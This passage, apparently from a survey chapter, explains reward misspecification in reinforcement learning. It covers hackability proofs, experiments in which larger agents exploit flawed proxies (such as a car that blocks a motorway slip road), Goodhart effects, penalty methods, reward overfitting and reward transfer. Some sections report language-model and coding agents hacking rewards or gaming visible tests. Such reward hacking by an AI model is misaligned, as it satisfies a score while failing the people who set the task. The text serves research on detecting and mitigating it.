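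Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they order the policies identically or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping preserves the order.

Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the proof works for any region of policies with some volume. The policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return form such a region, and so do the nearly deterministic policies.

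A finite set of policies may have none in the wedges where the proxy rises while the true reward falls. If we gradually alter the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking, they tie at the moment of the swap, which the definition of unhackability allows. Skalse and colleagues conclude that every finite set of policies has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used without stating, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a non-trivial reward can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse.

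In a finite environment the deterministic policies form a finite set, but a designer can still easily pick a hackable proxy. In the original example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy reward that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, the omitted features must not together outweigh any single feature the proxy keeps. Algorithms such as PPO train stochastic policies, so the result for finite sets gives them little protection.

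### Hackable is not the same as hacked

Suppose the designer rewards the robot with 1 for the attic and 2 for the kitchen. This understates the kitchen's value, and the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen on 40% of days to cleaning the attic every day, its proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 1 while its true reward falls from 1.2 to 1. But cleaning the kitchen every day maximises both rewards, so an algorithm that finds the optimal policy for the proxy does no harm.

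Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return that training would never reach, such as a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They suggest relaxing the definition by weighting each disagreement between the proxy and true rewards by how likely training is to encounter it, or by ignoring small disagreements.

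*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a version of the relaxation for small disagreements, but for errors in a simulator rather than in a reward. It proves that an imperfect simulator also misranks some pair of policies, unless it orders all of them correctly or gives them all the same return. It then bounds the size of the mistake. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1% at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum return is 10, and by the paper's formula the simulator can't reverse the true order of two policies if their returns differ by more than about 0.09 both in the simulator and in reality. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the limit is about 9. The possible error therefore grows from about 1% of the maximum return to 9% when the agent looks ten times further ahead.

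### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often training finds the bad policies. They used four simulated tasks: controlling autonomous cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of mistakes, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately.

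| Mistake in the proxy | Example from traffic | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalises lane changes too little | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Measures speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the wrong quantity to reward did more harm here than choosing the wrong weights, but there are so few proxies that the differences between rows are only suggestive.

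They mainly asked what happens as agents become more capable. They varied the size of the policy network by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task. As checks, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. With larger networks, the proxy reward typically rose and the true reward fell. In four of the five harmful cases the fall was sudden, with the agent behaving acceptably up to some network size and quite differently above it.

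The clearest case is a motorway merge. The agent controls a car joining from a slip road, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. Cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered cars waiting to join, so the average speed went up, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination. In a version of this task, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reported a true reward of about −57,400 for an agent trained on the proxy alone, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitates human drivers.

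Two of the other cases are less clear-cut. In the COVID task, the proxy left out political consequences, and larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions that arrive before visible signs of illness, but someone who cares only about health and the economy would call it an improvement. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's total cost as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, even after counting $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but treated health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

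More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward too. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards went up. Some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level. In another Riverraid test, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose and then fell during training. The table lists that proxy as harmless, presumably because the true reward didn't fall as networks got larger.

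Pan and colleagues also checked whether harmful proxies correlated poorly with the true reward. Across 30 runs of a given policy, the two usually had a clear positive correlation, even for agents exploiting the proxy. Only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation. The strongly correlated pairs they plotted showed no hacking, so correlation has some use as a warning sign, but a moderately good correlation doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe.

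### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A true reward that rises and then falls fits Goodhart's law, the economist's maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in grids, trees and randomly generated environments, all small enough to solve exactly. They blended a random true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies and includes drops of any size.

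The cleaning robot can illustrate their geometric explanation. In this example, the proxy now gives 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, while the true values remain 1 and 3. The robot starts by dividing its days evenly between idling, the attic and the kitchen.

| Stage of training | Idle | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
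| No idle days left | 0% | 67% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Proxy optimum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The fastest way to increase the proxy is to replace idle days with attic days. This also increases the true reward, since cleaning the attic is better than doing nothing. The proxy is flawed from the start, but the flaw does no harm until the idle days run out. After that, the robot can increase the proxy only by taking days away from the kitchen, which lowers the true reward.

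In larger environments, the possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward is a direction through this solid. Karwowski and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, ignoring any component that no policy can affect. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, steepest ascent on the proxy improves both rewards until the path reaches a face. The path then turns to follow the face, and its new direction may lower the true reward. The proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks at every turn, so later stretches are more likely to lower the true reward.

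This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer believes that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop at policy i as soon as the next step would give

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in the visit counts. The size of the proxy reward on the right again leaves out the component that no policy can affect. For the robot, the gain per unit of change is 1.41 until the idle days run out and 0.71 afterwards. This is a drop by half, and the sine of 30 degrees is one half, so a designer who thinks the angle might exceed 30 degrees should stop when the idle days run out. A designer who is sure that the angle is below 30 degrees can safely continue, because every reward that close to the proxy is higher for the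 attic than for the kitchen. The actual angle is about 71 degrees.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it is pessimistic because it stops when any reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would still be rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. If the robot's proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the bend would have left its return 17% below the best possible.

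The larger practical difficulty is estimating θ, which describes the distance to a reward that nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the agent's behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also needs the visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in a realistic simulator, and the estimates are noisy.

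### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues think that requiring a proxy to be unhackable is too strict to be useful. In their view, designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally.

Their definition therefore starts from a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. If the robot's reference policy is an even split of days, the proxy that favours the attic has a correlation of 0.33, and maximising it counts as hacking because the true reward falls from 1.33 to 1. The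 proxy of 1 for the attic and 2 for the kitchen is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues but not under this one.

The drawback of this leniency is that a poor reference policy sets a low bar. A robot with a true reward of 1.34 doesn't count as reward hacking by this definition, even though it could have reached 3. Other methods' guarantees have the same limitation when they use this definition. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense, and notes that the definition of Skalse and colleagues is stricter.

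The definition does support a useful bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into r times the true reward plus an error that has no correlation with the true reward. Optimisation can inflate the error, but only by moving the agent towards states and actions that the reference policy visits less often. Writing Δ for the change from the reference policy and σ for the standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

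$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the reference frequencies. It is the ratio of new to reference frequency for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. Their method keeps the bound as high as possible by training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With the recommended penalty, the robot cleans the attic on 68% of days and the kitchen on 32%, for a true reward of 1.64. The early-stopping rule would halt at almost the same policy.

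The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. The right penalty also depends on r, which the designer has to guess, and the method may find no improvement at all. The theorem does provide a test for improvement, since the true reward has gone up if the right-hand side of the bound is above zero.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train on human preferences. The KL divergence also measures the difference between two distributions, but this penalty compares the probabilities of actions instead of the frequencies of visits. The distinction disappears for a single reply to a prompt but can matter a great deal over many steps. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has almost the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but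 the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on tasks from Pan and colleagues. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for that method.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
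| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on visits also closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only 11%.

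### Objections to the reference-policy method

The "best penalty weight" in these results is the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer can't observe, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that the trained policies still visited states that the reference policy never reaches, where the bound doesn't apply. They traced this to too few updates of the auxiliary network that estimates visit frequencies. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits.

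Their own method maximises the true return in the worst case, over all rewards that have the assumed correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. When the robot has just run out of idle days, the earlier bound guarantees a gain of 0.17 in true reward, while the new one guarantees 0.33, which is the actual gain. The new bound is exact here only because the robot has so few options. In their experiments, the method did better on worst-case reward and about as well on true reward. The worst-case result is less impressive because the method optimises worst-case reward directly. The designer also still has to choose r.

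A more basic objection is that the desired behaviour may also be far from the reference policy. The robot ought to clean the kitchen every day. Under the proxy that favours the attic, this earns 1 per day, the same as the reference policy, so any penalty for moving away makes the best policy score below the reference policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested for this in gridworlds by comparing a safe policy, a hacking policy and the desired policy. The penalty's weight has to be low enough for the desired policy to outscore the safe one and high enough for the hacking policy to score below both. Often no weight met both conditions. With a KL penalty, two of the four settings had no suitable weight in any of ten runs.

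Several papers on language and image models identify limits of the KL penalty in particular:

- A KL penalty can't separate outputs that the reference model finds equally likely. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the regularised optimum then favours whichever output has the higher proxy reward, even if it is the worse one.
- The penalty limits how far the probability of hacking can rise above its level in the reference model. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, this keeps hacking rare only if the reference model rarely hacks to begin with.
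- If extreme overestimates are common enough, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier proof of this. The policy puts a tiny probability on a wildly overrated output, which changes the average reward a lot and the KL divergence hardly at all.

The theory can also be too pessimistic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied training in stages, with the current policy becoming the new reference after each stage. In theory, this should give the same result as a single run with a weaker penalty. The proxy rewards roughly matched, but the staged runs reached a significantly higher true reward. The path training takes seems to matter, which a theorem about the optimum can't capture.

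### Must more capability make things worse?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking increases with capability. A score compresses a rich goal into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find one that scores well without achieving the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replies that compression alone doesn't make hacking inevitable, because a single number can preserve the full ranking of outcomes that a particular task needs.

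According to theorems in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of stronger optimisation also depends largely on whether very good outcomes are more common than very large errors in the proxy. If they are, selecting for a high proxy score keeps finding good outcomes. As large errors become relatively more common, harder selection stops helping and eventually does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain methods with a single parameter controlling optimisation strength, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Training over many steps need not follow this pattern, since the path in the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues can bend many times.

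Experiments with language models give mixed results on whether larger or more capable models hack rewards more. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only above a certain model size, and its measure of hacking rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, though a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked in 11.9% of cases with the better reward and clean data.

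The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. These differences weaken the *SpecBench* result in particular. Pan and colleagues avoided much of the problem by varying one thing at a time, but they used small networks and deliberately faulty rewards.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. The models it studied solved problems honestly for a period, then some relapsed into hacking. On easier problems, one model never relapsed, but another that solved fewer of them still did. The experimenters then capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to hacking. So an agent that is better at the task may hack less because it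 gets enough reward from solving problems honestly.

This protection depends on how much reward the exploit earns. If cheating and solving the problem both earn the maximum reward, a highly capable agent gains nothing by cheating. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race, so better racing skills wouldn't have helped. More capability doesn't have to widen the gap between proxy and task, but enough optimisation will favour an exploit that earns more than doing the task perfectly.

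## Can a reward function be overfitted to the setup it was tuned on?

A designer tunes a reward function by watching what one algorithm, with one set of hyperparameters, learns from it in one environment. Booth and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm, hyperparameters, or environment changes. In their small grid world, a reward function's success in one setup gave almost no indication of its success in another.

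Their survey of 24 practitioners suggests why this matters outside a grid world. All 24 had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had most recently done so for a robot. Fifteen had drawn on someone else's reward function, which usually means moving it to a new context. When an agent's performance stalled at a poor level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. A designer who alternates between these changes ends up with a reward suited to the final algorithm.

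### The definition

Let M(τ) be the task metric for an episode τ. A designer tunes a reward in a few learning contexts D₁, which are a sample from a wider range of contexts D. Booth and colleagues call a reward function r₁ overfitted to D₁ if there is some alternative r₂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

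Here π with subscripts r and D is the policy trained with reward r in contexts D. The first inequality means that r₁ does better where the designer tuned it, and the second means that it does worse on average over the wider range.

Policy overfitting is a separate problem. For example, in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into one of five boxes. Even after training on 100 arrangements of the boxes, the arm did worse on new ones.

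### Food, water and four numbers

The test environment is Hungry Thirsty, adapted from the food-and-water grid world of Singh and colleagues. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it still can't eat while thirsty. On each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it then has to go back to the water to drink.

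A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The task metric, used as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. None of the reward values depend on the agent's location, so a designer has little room for shaping and therefore for overfitting.

Booth and colleagues filled the four places with values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each function in each setting, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. The settings varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates. The score was the task metric summed over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward function also scored badly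 if agents learned the right behaviour slowly.

Two of these rewards illustrate the definition. The table shows the number of steps per episode in which the agents were not hungry. Each figure is the midpoint of an interval that the team reported after training 1,000 more agents in each case.

| Reward function | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 27 | 38 |
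| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 44 | 38 | 41 |

If the wider range consists of just these two learning rates, the reward in the top row is overfitted to the lower one, because it performs best at that rate but slightly worse than another reward on average across the two.

Yet that reward describes the task correctly. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, and in episodes of fixed length neither change affects which policy is best. So a valid reward function can be overfitted. When the team varied the discount factor instead, the same reward beat or matched every other reward they retested at all three values. Whether a reward is overfitted therefore depends on which algorithms, settings and environments it ought to work with.

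### Changing the discount factor or the learning rate

The discount factor can change which policy is best. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents spent about 50 steps per episode not hungry at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 5 at 0.5. This reward penalises being only hungry slightly more than being both hungry and thirsty, so an agent that drinks receives a larger penalty until it reaches the food.

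Suppose the food is three steps from the water and, for simplicity, thirst never comes back. An agent that drinks and then goes to eat receives −0.1 on each of the first four steps and 0.5 on every step after that, while an agent that stays thirsty receives −0.05 on every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, going to eat has a return of about 47.6 and staying thirsty has a return of −5. At a discount factor of 0.5, going to eat has a return of −0.125 and staying thirsty has a return of −0.1, so the best policy is never to drink. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the lower discount factor has made the reward invalid.

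The learning rate can't change which policy is best, only how quickly and reliably the agent finds it. But changing the learning rate altered the ranking of the reward functions about as much as changing the discount factor did.

Booth and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they have no relationship. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two contexts agree on which reward function is better for about 54% of pairs.

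| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation | Agreement on a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
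| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

### Changing the algorithm

The last six rows compare Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training one deep agent took 3 to 9 minutes on the team's machine, so they couldn't test thousands of reward functions. They used 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand in a separate study, all valid in at least the easy layouts of the grid.

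The closest agreement was between PPO and A2C, which learn in similar ways. The task metric itself was the best of the 107 rewards for both, and no other pair of algorithms had the same best reward.

One reward function, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], gave a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, meaning the A2C agents were free of hunger on about 107 steps out of a million. The function gives 0.2 per step for sitting beside the water, and the A2C agents may have settled there, although the team doesn't report what they did.

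These results probably overstate the disagreement between contexts. An average over ten agents is noisy, and noise lowers the correlation between two rankings even when the rewards perform alike in both contexts. Ranking the rewards twice in the *same* context would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but the paper doesn't do this. Picking the most extreme cases out of thousands also favors results that were extreme partly by chance. When the team trained 30 more agents with the reward that had separated DDQN from A2C, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was roughly half as large as before. When they retested the supposed winners at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, the winner from 0.99 did better than both.

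With only 107 rewards, each correlation between algorithms is also uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction, so the algorithms could agree weakly but not strongly. The large individual differences are more reliable, since those between hyperparameters held up over 1,000 further runs.

This complicates comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to see whether it matters. If performance falls, the component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the full version it was tuned with. Booth and colleagues recommend specifying the reward twice, once as the task metric that defines the problem and once as a training reward that can be tuned for each algorithm like any other hyperparameter. Under that rule, using separate rewards for PPO and FastTD3, as Seo and colleagues needed to do in their humanoid experiments,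 would be ordinary tuning.

### Thirty experts

Most of the 5,196 rewards came from a grid of numbers, including many that no sensible designer would have chosen. So Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards for the same task. Eighteen were PhD students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to count as an "expert", which is a fairly low bar.

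Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 one.

Each of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of participants still shaped their rewards, and they tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

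#### Invalid rewards

To check whether a submitted reward was valid, the team computed a near-optimal policy for it without using the participant's learning algorithm, then compared that policy's score with the best achievable score. They repeated this for different placements of the food and water.

| Grid | Participants | Valid in the easiest layout | Valid in the hardest layout |
|---|---|---|---|
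| 6 by 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The other 53% submitted a reward that failed to specify the task in at least one layout. The software drew a new layout for each training run, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the 12 possible layouts, and perhaps none of the hard ones.

The participants' comments suggest a common cause. In 83% of sessions, the participant ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them rewards to match. One reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy under those rewards is to drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

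#### Overfitted rewards

To test for overfitting, the team set aside each participant's algorithm and hyperparameters and trained new DDQN, PPO and A2C agents, at standard settings, on every reward function the participant had tried. They counted the submitted reward function as overfitted if one the participant had discarded beat it by at least 20,000 points (4 steps per episode) with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had submitted an overfitted one.

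One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards have similar proportions, but the numbers in the second are far larger. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy, but it changes the size of every update. Before their experiments, Booth and colleagues suspected that large rewards combined with a high learning rate would make training less likely to converge.

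The 68% figure comes from a lenient test. Someone with three discarded rewards could meet its criterion in any of nine comparisons, possibly by chance. The test also doesn't check the first half of the definition, that the submitted reward was better in the setup the person used, so the person could simply have chosen a worse reward by mistake. An appendix reports a stricter test that averages performance over the three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 people (46%) overfitted. This test is closer to the second half of the definition, so 46% is probably the better figure to quote. Neither percentage is comparable with the rank correlations, which come from a different kind of test, and all of these results come from a single domain.

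### One expert's reward, worked through

One participant submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. The agent gets −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This reward function is valid when the food and water are close together but invalid when they are far apart.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose thirst always returns exactly 10 steps after the agent leaves the water, drinking takes no time, and there is no discounting. The agent can stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.5 per step, or it can commute. If the food is d steps away, a round trip consists of d steps walking there (hungry but not thirsty), 10 − d steps eating, and d steps walking back (hungry and thirsty). The average reward per step is

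$$\frac{0.5\,d + 1\times(10-d) - 0.05\,d}{10+d}$$

The two distances below are the shortest and longest in the 4-by-4 grid.

| Distance to food | Steps walking there | Steps eating | Steps walking back | Average reward, commuting | Average reward, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

When the food is 3 steps away, the agent goes back and forth between the food and the water and spends more than half its time eating. When the food is 9 steps away, the agent stays at the water and never eats. The best policy switches from going back and forth to staying at the water when the distance reaches about 5 steps.

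Under the task metric, commuting over 9 steps earns only 0.05 per step, but staying at the water earns nothing, so the agent should still make the trip. For the participant's reward to produce the same behaviour, the 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty would have to drop below about 0.055. The designer meant this reward to encourage drinking, which the agent must do before it can eat. But the agent can keep drinking indefinitely, and the longer the walk, the more rewarding this is compared with commuting.

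This participant understood the danger, and remarked at some point in the session that an agent with a positive reward in that state "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". But understanding the general problem wasn't enough to choose the right number, which depends on the distance. Booth and colleagues see results like this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete specification.

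### When actions lead somewhere new

Moving the food changes how far the agent has to walk. Changing the dynamics, the rules that determine what each action does, is more drastic. For instance, a robot with a damaged leg has the same goal as before but has to move differently to reach it.

The clearest analysis comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain an expert's observed behaviour. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) examines when an inferred reward remains correct after the dynamics change. The argument applies equally to hand-written rewards.

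The problem lies in how the designer implements a shaping bonus. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. If the code looks up the real s′, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. But a designer, or an inference algorithm, may write the bonus as a function of the current state and the action only. In an environment without randomness, where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the bonus is then

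$$\gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

The two formulas give identical rewards in training, but the second has the training dynamics T built in. If the actions later lead elsewhere, it keeps rewarding the agent for where they used to lead.

#### A two-action example

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The agent starts at a junction and has two actions, here called left and right. In training, left leads to room A and right leads to room B. From either room the agent returns to the junction, receiving a reward of 1 on the way back from A and −1 on the way back from B. There is no discounting. The best policy is to keep going left.

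A designer could speed up learning by giving the reward earlier, when the agent chooses. The potential is 0 at the junction, 1 in room A and −1 in room B. With this shaping, going left earns 1 immediately and the return journey earns 0.

Suppose someone swaps the doors, so that the left door leads to B and the right door leads to A. The table shows the total reward for one round trip.

| Reward function | Training: left | Training: right | Doors swapped: left | Doors swapped: right |
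|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shaping based on the room actually reached | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shaping written as a fixed bonus for each action | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

All three rewards are the same in training, so testing there can't tell them apart. After the swap, an agent with the fixed bonus goes left forever and loses 1 in true reward on every trip. Retraining it from scratch in the new building wouldn't help, because the reward it learns from is now wrong.

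### Which rewards transfer?

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled over a set of dynamics if its best policy matches the true reward's best policy under every one of them. They prove two results for the case where the true reward depends only on the state:

- A learned reward that is disentangled for all possible dynamics must itself depend only on the state.
- If a learned reward depends only on the state and gives the right policy in the training environment, it equals the true reward plus a constant. This requires the training dynamics to meet a condition called decomposability.

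The reasoning behind the second result is short. Two rewards that give the same policy in training can differ only by a shaping term, so the learned reward r′ satisfies

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

for some function f of the state. Neither r′ nor r depends on the action, so the shaping term can't either. Every action available in a state must therefore lead to states with the same value of f. Decomposability means that such links connect all the states: two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links count. Then f has the same value everywhere, and the shaping term is only a constant.

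In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a gap in this condition when transitions are random. In their counterexample, the agent can never leave state 1 or state 3, and from state 2 it moves to any of the three with equal probability. State 2 links all three states, but f can still take the values 0, 1 and 2, because only the *average* of f over the next states matters, and from state 2 that average is 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the learned reward would be off by 0, −0.01 and −0.02 in the three states. These errors are small, but over an endless stay in state 3 they add up to −2 after discounting. The team proposes a stricter condition on the transition probabilities but concedes that nobody can check it when the dynamics are unknown.

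The requirement that the true reward depend only on the state is a bigger limitation for hand-designed rewards. Common locomotion rewards penalise torque and abrupt changes in action. If the designer actually cares about energy use, the true reward depends on actions and the theorem no longer applies.

#### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called AIRL. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to behave in ways the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier's internal score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms capture the shaping, and only g is used as the reward in the new environment.

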